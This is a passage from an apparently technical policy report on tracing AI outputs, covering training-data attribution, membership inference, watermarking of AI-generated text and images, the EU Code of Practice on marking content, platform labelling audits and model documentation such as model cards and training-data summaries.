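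The ban on users' own code is also a serious restriction. The prototype runs only classification and regression jobs in one toolkit, TensorFlow, so the bank could not have fine-tuned BankGPT on it. The platform also hashes whatever the engineer uploads. If the engineer falsely describes scraped web pages as licensed transcripts, the record will identify the correct file but contain the false description.

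*AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a passport for medical AI that records who collected and anonymised each patient's data, who marked up the scans and how many years of experience that person had. The software automatically saves versions of the data and code, settings and test results, and the developer fills in what it cannot detect, such as the model's purpose and ethical risks. The paper demonstrates the passport on a model that outlines prostate lesions, within a project that has data on more than 14,300 patients. The passport gives a fuller history than AIBoMGen and goes further back, but its software runs in the developer's own pipeline, so it offers less protection against a developer who wants to mislead.

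### Testing for training use from outside

The guide's publisher will probably never see the supplier's records. It could try membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data from how the model responds to it. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, but they also give high probabilities to text that is easy to predict. To tell these apart, the publisher needs to know what probabilities the same model would have given the guide if it hadn't been trained on it.

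Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody outside the developer of a large commercial model can put a limit on a test's false positive rate, the chance of accusing a developer who never used the text in question. A publisher testing whether a model was trained on its guide would have to retrain the model without the guide, and it has neither the money nor the rest of the training data. Comparing the guide with texts written after the model's training ended does not solve the problem, because newer texts mention different people, products and dates.

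In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on particular documents with one trained without them. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its OLMo 2 models. They reran a 50-billion-token stage of the one-billion-parameter model's training, inserting one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The institute's original run used the same data except for those documents, so it showed how the model behaved without them.

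Even with this ideal comparison, a document used only once in training was hard to detect. The standard test gave a training document a higher score than an outside document 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of outside documents, it caught 3.8 per cent of training documents. If a publisher tested 1,000 documents, of which the developer had used 100, the test would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag nine.

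A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source caught 31.4 per cent, but it used the original run for comparison, which no real claimant would have. Tests with no comparison model did little better than guessing. Attacks also performed poorly in other studies. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), a strong attack with many comparison models never ranked documents correctly more than 70 per cent of the time under typical training conditions. None of the attacks in *CheckMIABench* (2026) did significantly better than chance on the Pythia family of open models.

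Training on a collection is much easier to detect than training on a single document. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 when the comparison was an earlier published version of the model, which is more realistic. The test also caught most documents once the model had been trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. A publisher with hundreds of guides therefore has a much better chance than someone who wrote only one, provided the publisher also has similar texts that the developer certainly did not use and can read the model's token probabilities.

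A publisher that plans ahead can avoid the problem of the missing comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random nine-digit number to each article before publication. The publisher later ranks all the possible numbers by how likely the model finds them, and claims training use if its own is among the top *k*. If the developer never used the article, the model has no reason to favour that number, so

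*false positive rate ≤ k / |X|*

where *|X|* is the count of possible numbers, here a billion. A number in the top thousand would therefore have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being a coincidence. This does nothing for a guide that has been online for ten years without such a number.

### Matching the output to a text

If a model reproduces a long passage, that is also strong evidence that it was trained on the passage, because it is very unlikely to do so by chance. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. That is high for a sequence of 50 tokens, since even a model that gave each correct token a 90 per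 cent chance would produce the whole sequence only 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

In tests of 14 models on 200 books, most models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, and it reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel when given the opening words. Extracting a text from a model is evidence that the model can reproduce the text and was trained on it, but a failed extraction shows very little about training, since a model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it.

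If the training data is available, an investigator can search it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace to do this for the OLMo models. It finds the longest stretches of a reply that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps about 23 of these for a typical reply, choosing those made up of the rarest words, and fetches up to ten documents containing each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the conversation. Because the index is sorted like a dictionary, the system can search 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds.

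The bank cannot run OLMoTrace on a model whose training data is secret. The supplier could run it privately, but the bank would then have to trust that the supplier had searched all of the data.

Word-for-word matching can also miss the source of text that has changed slightly. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace often failed to find the true source of longer pieces of code after their variables were renamed. It can also suggest false matches because it joins overlapping stretches of text into one highlight. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the joined text may appear nowhere in the training data.

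Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the reply. If BankGPT writes "your home may be repossessed if you do not keep up repayments", OLMoTrace might return ten mortgage websites, but the model could have learned this standard warning from thousands of others. The results also don't show that the model looked up those websites, because OLMoTrace searches after the model has finished writing. The "double-check" feature in Google's Gemini app also searches after the answer is written. It finds web pages similar to parts of the answer, and a customer could easily mistake them for the answer's sources.

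### Estimating influence

Training-data attribution tries to measure how much each training example contributed to an output. The most direct method is to retrain the model without one example and see what changes, but this would take a separate training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

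*I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)*

- *z* is a training example, such as one of the bank's transcripts, and *z′* is the text under investigation, such as the disputed reply.
- *θ* stands for the model's weights at the end of training.
- *L* is the loss, which is high when the model finds a text unlikely.
- *∇L* is the gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The *ᵀ* turns the list on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
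- *H* is the Hessian, a square table that describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse, *H⁻¹*, converts the pull of one example into an estimate of how far the weights would move without it.

A high positive score means that removing *z* would make the reply less likely. The formula estimates the effect of very slightly reducing the importance of *z* and assumes that removing it completely would have a proportional effect. It also assumes that training reached a point where no small change to the weights could reduce the loss, which is rarely true of large neural networks.

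The Hessian makes the calculation impractical because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up about four million terabytes. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and replace the Hessian with something simpler, or leave it out. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), one such method, LoRIF, has been used on models with 70 billion parameters. Computation is no longer the main obstacle, but the accuracy of the estimates is still in doubt.

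Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on small models that they trained with and without particular material. They checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from that material. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent did. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30 per cent, while a keyword search achieved 100 per cent. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the best figure was 35 per cent, though many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, for example because they mentioned the city but not the country.

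Facts that appear in many documents are especially hard to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. TRAK, a leading attribution method, found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10 per cent when each appeared in 50. The share found by EK-FAC, another leading method, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

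They traced part of the problem to the usual loss. If the model predicts a word with probability *p*, the gradient for that word contains a factor of *1 − p*. A word the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence therefore contributes very little to the gradient, even if it is the word that states the fact. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points. This is a large improvement, though it comes mostly from artificial facts with a known source.

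A method called MAGIC can compute the exact influence of training examples under certain training conditions. But *MathaMAGICal* (2026) notes that the score describes only the training run it came from. A second run with different random choices may rank the examples differently.

The bank has a better option for its own transcripts because fine-tuning takes fairly little compute. It could remove every call in which staff recommended the unsuitable mortgage, fine-tune the model again several times and count how often the bad advice returns. Removing the calls together matters because removing any one of them might change nothing. The bank cannot run this test on the supplier's training data.

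Hohensinner and colleagues, who surveyed 95 publications, write in their introduction that LLMs cannot yet link what they generate to the data it originally came from. This is true of a model on its own, because its weights contain no references to the texts that shaped them, but it is too broad as a claim about traceability in general. Their literature search ended in March 2025, just before OLMoTrace appeared. The claim is most accurate for influence, where estimates are still unreliable. It holds for repetition when the training data is secret, unless someone already has the text to compare. It does not hold for repetition when the data is open, and it does not apply to training use or retrieval, which people can establish from records kept outside the model.

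### Establishing which model lies underneath

The bank may also want to know whether its supplier built the base model or adapted someone else's. A developer can sign the hash of a model's weights, which lets the bank confirm that it has the file the developer released. But further training changes the weights and produces an unrelated hash, so the bank can't identify the model's parent from the signature. A signed training record can identify the parent if it includes the parent's hash, as AIBoMGen's does when a job starts from an existing model. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking these records into a complete lineage for future work.

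More often, the developer names the base model in its documentation. This takes almost no effort, but it is voluntary, and outsiders may have no way to check the claim.

An outsider who doubts a model's declared origin can look for a behavioural fingerprint by sending the same unusual prompts to that model and the suspected original, then checking whether their answers are more alike than those of unrelated models. The original developer can also train its model to give a strange reply to a secret prompt, in the hope that any descendant will give the same reply. These tests can miss a descendant if later training has changed its behaviour. They can also wrongly link two models because they learned from similar data or because one was trained on the other's outputs.

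Even a test with a low error rate can produce a false match when an investigator compares many models. If the test wrongly links unrelated models 1 per cent of the time, comparing a suspect model with 200 unrelated ones gives an 87 per cent chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A match with a model that the investigator already had reason to suspect is therefore much stronger evidence than one found in a broad search.

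The best-known recent dispute involved much simpler evidence. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, VentureBeat reported, a developer known as Fynn intercepted the tool's network traffic and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did so again.

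The identifier alone did not prove the model's origin, since Cursor could have called the model anything, but both companies confirmed it. Cursor executive Lee Robinson acknowledged the connection and said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) also reported. So much further training might have made it hard to identify the base with a fingerprint test. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the base model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

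A company with permission to use a model may still have to credit it. VentureBeat described Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 as commercially licensed, but suggested that Cursor might not at first have met the licence's attribution requirements. One of Cursor's founders called the omission a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says the company chose it after internal tests. It describes the data for the next stage of training as "a large code-dominated data mix". Kimi K2.5 is also the declared base of the next version, Composer 2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists that version's additional pretraining among the undisclosed details.

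## Marking and detecting AI-generated output

A log or a training record helps only the people who can open it. Suppose the bank's customer pastes the assistant's reply into an online forum, and a stranger who has only the text wonders whether an AI system wrote it. To help such people, a provider can attach signed metadata to a file, put a watermark in the content itself, or keep a fingerprint or searchable copy of what its system generated.

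### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about where a file came from, how people edited it and whether AI was involved. Companies usually present manifests to the public as "Content Credentials".

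An image generator that supports the standard writes the statements and a hash of the picture into a manifest, then signs the manifest with a private key. It attaches a certificate in which another organisation confirms whose key it is. A checking program first verifies the signature, which fails if someone has altered the statements. It then hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the manifest, which will differ if someone has altered the picture.

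A valid signature does not guarantee that the signed statements are true, and the same applies to a signed training record. Since October 2023, Leica has sold a camera that signs its photographs, and a photographer could use it to take a correctly signed picture of a staged scene.

Manifests are also easy to lose because they are stored alongside the picture in the file. Taking a screenshot, re-encoding the picture or uploading it to most websites creates a new file without the manifest. People lose manifests this way every day without meaning to hide anything.

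### A text watermark, worked through

Text pasted into a forum has nowhere to carry a manifest, so any mark has to be in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published an influential early way of doing this. Before the model picks each token, the software takes three steps:

1. It hashes the previous token and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
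2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is *γ*, often one half.
3. The software raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, then lets the model draw as usual.

When the model gives "suitable" and "appropriate" similar probabilities, the boost often determines which one it picks. After "Barack", the probability of "Obama" is already so high that the boost has almost no effect.

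The detector does not need the model. Anyone who knows the splitting rule can recreate the lists, count the green tokens and calculate

*z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))*

where *g* is the number of green tokens and *T* the total. A person who has never heard of the lists should use about *γT* green tokens, and *z* measures how far the text exceeds that, in standard deviations. For a text of 200 tokens with 130 green,

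*z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2*

About one in 90,000 human-written texts would score this high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging texts with a *z* above 4, which would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human-written texts. When they generated 200-token texts with a small open model, the average text had 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of them. Most of the texts it missed were highly predictable, including passages the model had memorised from human authors.

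A shorter text with nearly the same share of green tokens is much weaker evidence:

| | 200 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Green tokens | 130 | 33 |
| Green tokens expected by chance | 100 | 25 |
| *z* | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Chance that a human text scores this high | About 1 in 90,000 | About 1 in 85 |
| False flags in a million human texts | About 11 | About 12,000 |

The formula is an approximation that underestimates false flags for short texts. An exact calculation for the 50-token text gives about 16,000. That text would need 40 green tokens to match the longer text's score of 4.2.

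The "1 in 85" figure is the chance that the detector flags a human text, not the chance that a flagged text is human. Suppose a forum checks a million human comments and 10,000 watermarked ones, all 50 tokens long, and flags every comment with at least 33 green tokens. Even if it catches every watermarked comment, over half of the comments it flags will have been written by people.

The formula also treats each token as independent of the others, but real writing repeats phrases. If "rate" happens to be green after "fixed", a mortgage adviser who writes "fixed rate" twenty times adds twenty green tokens to the count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated phrase only once.

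Copying and pasting leaves the pattern intact, but editing weakens it. Suppose a copy-editor replaces 50 scattered tokens in the 200-token text. Each replacement gets a new colour at random, and so does the token after it, because its green list depends on the token before it. About 100 tokens then have an even chance of being green. The expected green count falls from 130 to 115, and *z* falls to about 2.1, which about 1 in 59 human texts would reach.

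### What deployed watermarks have changed

The green-list method makes the model favour some words over others, which can harm the writing. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which avoids this by choosing each token through a small tournament. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates using the model's own probabilities. A secret key, combined with the four preceding tokens, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. Most of the paper's experiments used 30 rounds, with new scores in each.

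The same two words would get different scores after a different four tokens, so neither is consistently favored. Each word's chance of being chosen, averaged over the random scores, equals the probability the model gave it.

To check a text, the detector recomputes the scores and averages them. Human text should average about 0.5. In the first round, two different candidates both score 0 only a quarter of the time, so the winner averages 0.75. When the model is so certain of the next token that both candidates are the same, the average is still 0.5 and the token provides no evidence. Like a green list, a tournament therefore depends on the model having more than one plausible next token.

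SynthID-Text also skips the watermark when the same four tokens have already appeared in a reply, since repeating the same bias can make a model loop. Its detector can return no verdict when the score is unclear, which reduces errors but leaves some texts unclassified.

Google tested the scheme on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 per cent and thumbs-down by 0.02 per cent, neither statistically significant. In a separate test on a smaller model, the watermark slowed generation by 0.57 per cent. Slower generation and lower quality are therefore weak objections to this kind of watermark. As in 2023, it works less well on texts that are short, predictable or heavily rewritten.

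### Fingerprints and output logs

A provider can also keep a record of what it generated, without altering the content. For images and sound, it can store a fingerprint, also known as a perceptual hash. Unlike the cryptographic hashes used in logs, perceptual hashes are designed to be similar for similar files.

A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 bits. A compressed copy might differ from the original in three or four bits, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about half of them. The provider searches its database of hashes for close matches. It can still find a picture after someone has stripped the metadata, but heavy cropping or redrawing may change too many bits. Allowing more bits to differ will catch more altered copies but also wrongly match more pictures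 that merely look alike.

A provider can store its text outputs word for word and search them. This works on short replies and predictable sentences, where watermarks fail. An exact search misses a reply once someone has changed a word, so the provider also needs a way to find near matches. A match on a common sentence proves little, because a person could easily have written it. Dathathri and colleagues object that this approach requires storing every interaction with the model, which creates obvious privacy risks. If the provider deletes the log after a month, it can no longer recognise anything older. Unlike BankGPT's audit trail, an output log lets an outsider check only whether the system produced a given text.

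### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU has turned these techniques into a detailed set of commitments. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced on 10 June. It helps providers show that they meet their marking duty under the AI Act. Its central requirement depends on the type of content:

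| Content | Marks that signatories must apply |
|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs and Word documents | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, over 200 tokens | A watermark |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | None |
| Output that cannot leave a closed, mainly instructive product | One mark of either kind |

Most media need both signed metadata and a watermark because each makes up for the other's weakness. Signed metadata can hold details and is easy to verify, but it is also easy to remove. A watermark holds little information but stays with the content. Free-form text cannot carry metadata as a backup. Many of BankGPT's replies would probably be too short to need any mark. A provider may use a single technique for any content if it can show the authorities that the technique performs at least as well as the two together.

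Signatories must also provide free detectors, although signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free access. Where a text detector is less reliable, the provider may restrict it to verified experts until better methods arrive. This restriction makes sense because detectors can falsely flag short texts, but someone reading a forum post may then have no way to check it.

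Users can download a signed detection result that includes a hash of the content, the detector's identity and the time. If the bank's customer submits the reply and gets a positive result, the bank can later confirm that the detector tested exactly that text. Where feasible, the result must also indicate whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose adding a certificate before a system goes on sale and recalibrating the detector afterwards, because ordinary edits weaken the evidence and human writing can resemble machine-generated text.

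Fingerprinting and logging are optional, and a provider must not rely on them alone. A provider that uses them must store only outputs and let users control what it keeps and for how long. The Code states that this creates no general commitment to log or retain prompts. The Code therefore helps people recognise a system's output but does not require the records that would explain how the system produced it.

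The Code requires providers to test for errors but sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers may use their own. Under the Code, each provider has its own watermark detector for now, but by 2 February 2027 signatories must make it easier to find the right one, for example through a common way of sending queries, a public signpost in the content or a shared detector.

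### How providers are implementing it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed the Code in July 2026 along with about 190 others. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which the company published in August, says that new models will watermark text with a version of SynthID-Text and that supported files will carry C2PA credentials. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region.

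Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now support text watermarks, including many from before August. Six of the older models may not watermark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Anyone can check a file with a free tool, but the text detector is in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to certain companies that must check their own output.

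A positive result means that Claude may have written or processed the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press office could give its own press release an AI signature by asking Claude to tidy or translate it. This is right for translation, because Claude chooses every word. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, nearly all the words are still the author's, and Anthropic expects that the trace will often be too faint to detect.

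Outsiders have struggled to confirm that the watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for it without the key, using ten versions of a published test. The test gave Claude unfinished sentences ending in particular strings of digits and asked it to complete each with one of four words. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, the same digits should shift Claude's choice in the same direction however the sentence begins. None of the ten versions found any sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked.

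In a redesigned test, Fable's choice varied by 57 percentage points depending on the digits, compared with 7 and 12 points for two related models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark varied by 59 points on the same test.

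The most persuasive evidence came in November, after Anthropic had begun marking the two related models. With the same prompts, Sonnet 5 rose from 12 points to 47, with a pattern like Fable's. Haiku 4.5 barely changed, and nobody has explained why. It is one of the six models that can lose the mark when their settings are changed, but Desyatirikov used the defaults. He considers a watermark the most likely explanation for Fable's results, but only Anthropic's detector can confirm whether a particular reply has one. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) argues that without independent checks, users can reasonably assume the worst about watermarks, for instance that they make generated code less reliable.

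Other large providers have made more progress with images than with text. OpenAI combines C2PA with SynthID on images, is adding audio and is still working on text. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* reports that OpenAI's public checker covers only its own products. Search Engine Journal reported that Google's watermark covers text from the Gemini app and website. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. Companies that use the same technique may still need separate detectors, because each can have its own key.

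### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Most people see AI-generated pictures and videos on social media, where they depend on the platform to read the mark and display a label. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested whether platforms do this (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten AI tools, posted them from new accounts and looked for labels 24 hours later. Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable signal.

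| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| Total | 36 of 59 (61 per cent) |

All four platforms labeled all of Gemini's files. Instagram and X also labeled OpenAI's files, but TikTok and YouTube did not, even though the files carried both C2PA metadata and SynthID. TikTok and YouTube were at fault, since the other two platforms had acted on the same marks.

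Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original metadata was gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers detect had survived. This supports the Code's requirement for two marks. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own AI label to the downloaded file, so a file saved from another platform could easily be shared again with less information than it had when first posted.

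Earlier audits by the news outlet Indicator suggest that labelling has improved. In October 2025, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 AI-generated posts. In March 2026, it tested more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half, TikTok a third and Instagram 15 of 105 images. By September, Instagram labelled all five files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with those companies' tools. Five files are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the change on Instagram is unlikely to be due to chance.

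Some failures come from a mismatch between formats. Meta's image generator records AI use in a metadata field maintained by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images in March. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they were not reading that field.

Labelling is much less consistent for posts in general circulation. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for topics such as war, floods and elections, and had experts examine a sample of posts. They identified 43 deepfakes (realistic fakes of people, places or events), of which only 14, or 33 per cent, carried a platform's label. This figure does not show where the process failed. Some creators may have used tools that add no mark, some marks may have been lost along the way, and the platforms may have missed marks that were still there. The experts required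 clear visual signs before calling something AI-generated, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

Platforms can also mistakenly label human work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms that rely on embedded signals to identify AI content, but only Pinterest and Vimeo let creators appeal a wrong label.

### What a mark can establish

A strong positive result from the supplier's detector would be good evidence that the supplier's model wrote or processed much of the forum post. It would not identify the bank, because thousands of other firms may use the same model with the same watermark. It would not identify the customer either. Anthropic states that nothing in its watermark or key would let anyone recover the user, the organisation or the conversation. A provider could design a mark that identified its users, but then every text those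 users published would carry a hidden identifier.

The mark does not show whether advice is good or bad. If the assistant quotes the correct interest rate to one customer and last month's rate to another, both replies carry the same kind of pattern. The mark also does not identify who was at fault, since the error may have come from the catalogue, the template or the model. A signed manifest can include the model's version and the time, which helps narrow down the source of the error, but the Code only encourages providers to add these details.

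A negative result is even weaker evidence. Suppose half the pictures on a website are AI-generated, and a detector finds marks on 20 per cent of those and never flags a real photograph. Of every 100 pictures, 10 test positive. Of the other 90, 40 are AI-generated, so a picture with no detectable mark has a 44 per cent chance of being AI-generated, compared with 50 per cent before the test. Some people also remove marks deliberately, and Delbianco and colleagues think it is impossible to make a text watermark that nobody can remove.

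Marks are therefore most useful for sorting large amounts of content and for deciding which provider to ask. In the bank's case, they cannot show whether the customer posted the assistant's reply in full or changed the recommendation first, because changing only the name of the mortgage would leave the watermark almost untouched. To find out, the bank would have to compare the post with the reply it stored.

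## Model documentation

Developers use documents to record what they designed a model to do and where they expect it to fail. Neither the bank's log nor a watermark would show this. The documents differ in who writes them and who they are written for.

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Whoever assembled a dataset | Developers who may train a model on it | How the authors collected and cleaned the data, what it covers, suitable uses |
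| Model card | The model's developer | Other developers choosing a model | Intended uses, test results, limitations, ethical considerations |
| System card | The company releasing a model or product | Customers, researchers and the public | Tests before release, risks, safeguards around the model |
| Technical file | The provider | Regulators, usually in confidence | Design, data, tests and risk controls, in enough detail to check against the law |
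| Public training-data summary | The provider of a general-purpose model | Copyright holders and the public | Types, sources and rough amounts of training data |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, taking the idea from the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019 as a short form with set headings, such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations".

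### One system card and the bank's five questions

Suppose the bank had built BankGPT on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. It covers two configurations of the same model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its safeguards block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

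Anthropic wrote the model card before the customer opened the chat, and without information about the bank's template, fine-tuning or product catalogue. This limited what the review team could learn from the card.

| Question | What the card could contribute | What the team would still need |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A description of the base model | The customer's question, the reply and the settings at the time |
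| Which component caused it? | Test results that make a fault in the base model more or less likely | Tests of the bank's own templates, data and fine-tuned versions |
| Who authorised it? | Anthropic's account of its own release | The bank's approvals and waivers |
| Did it breach a standard? | The supplier's stated limits, in case the bank ignored one | The assistant's approved scope, the lending policy and the law |
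| What remedy follows? | Nothing | A forum with the power to order one |

The card would be most useful in the search for a cause. If Anthropic had reported that the model often lost track of figures in long conversations, for example, the team would look into that early. But a good test result would not rule out the base model as the cause, because the bank's fine-tuning may have changed how it behaves.

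The team would also need the bank's log to know which card to read, because there were three versions of Fable in five months. Anthropic published a card for Fable 5 in June, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) followed on 9 November. Much of the newest card concerns dangers that have little to do with mortgages. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its chapters on biological threats, cybersecurity and the safety of agents, among others.

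### What model cards leave out

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with the requirements in AI ethics guidelines. They compiled 43 requirements, mainly from 26 guidelines and three documentation frameworks, and checked ten cards from the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Earlier researchers had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models popular in early 2025. Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements, while the five cards for popular models together covered 11.

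Three of the requirements concern traceability. A developer should explain where, how and when it obtained and processed the training data, how it logs changes to the model and data, and how it logs users' interactions. None of the ten cards explained any of these. Five provided training or evaluation data, but readers still don't know where the developers got the data or what they removed.

The form itself is part of the problem. By the same count, Google's original framework covers only 20 of the 43 requirements, and only one of the three on traceability, so a developer could complete every heading and still leave out most of the history. However, ten cards is a small sample, with no system card from a leading developer. All ten also linked to further documentation, which may have filled some of the gaps.

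Many models have no card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a large study of Hugging Face by Liang and colleagues, who found cards for only 44.2 per cent of models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 major developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their policies on misuse. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell how much of a good test result comes from the model having been trained on the questions.

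The average was 58 in 2024, but this comparison exaggerates the decline because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy and added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. The nine companies also scored in 2024 averaged about 49 in 2025. Some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

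According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent. Six of the 13 companies in the index, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero in the category that covers basic facts such as a model's size and architecture.

The index includes indicators for a published change log and a versioning policy, both of which would help the bank. But it measures what companies disclose, so a developer with excellent internal records could still score badly.

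### Training-data summaries

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's AI Office supplies a six-page template, which covers the provider and model, the sources of the data, and how the provider dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 checks. They grade each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it). In January 2026 they found only five documents to grade, one of which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI had apparently published none. Open Future noted in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI and Google had instead put very brief descriptions of their data in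 the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

The number of summaries rose quickly once regulators could enforce the rule. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) was published on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries and lists 46 models that seem to need one but lack it.

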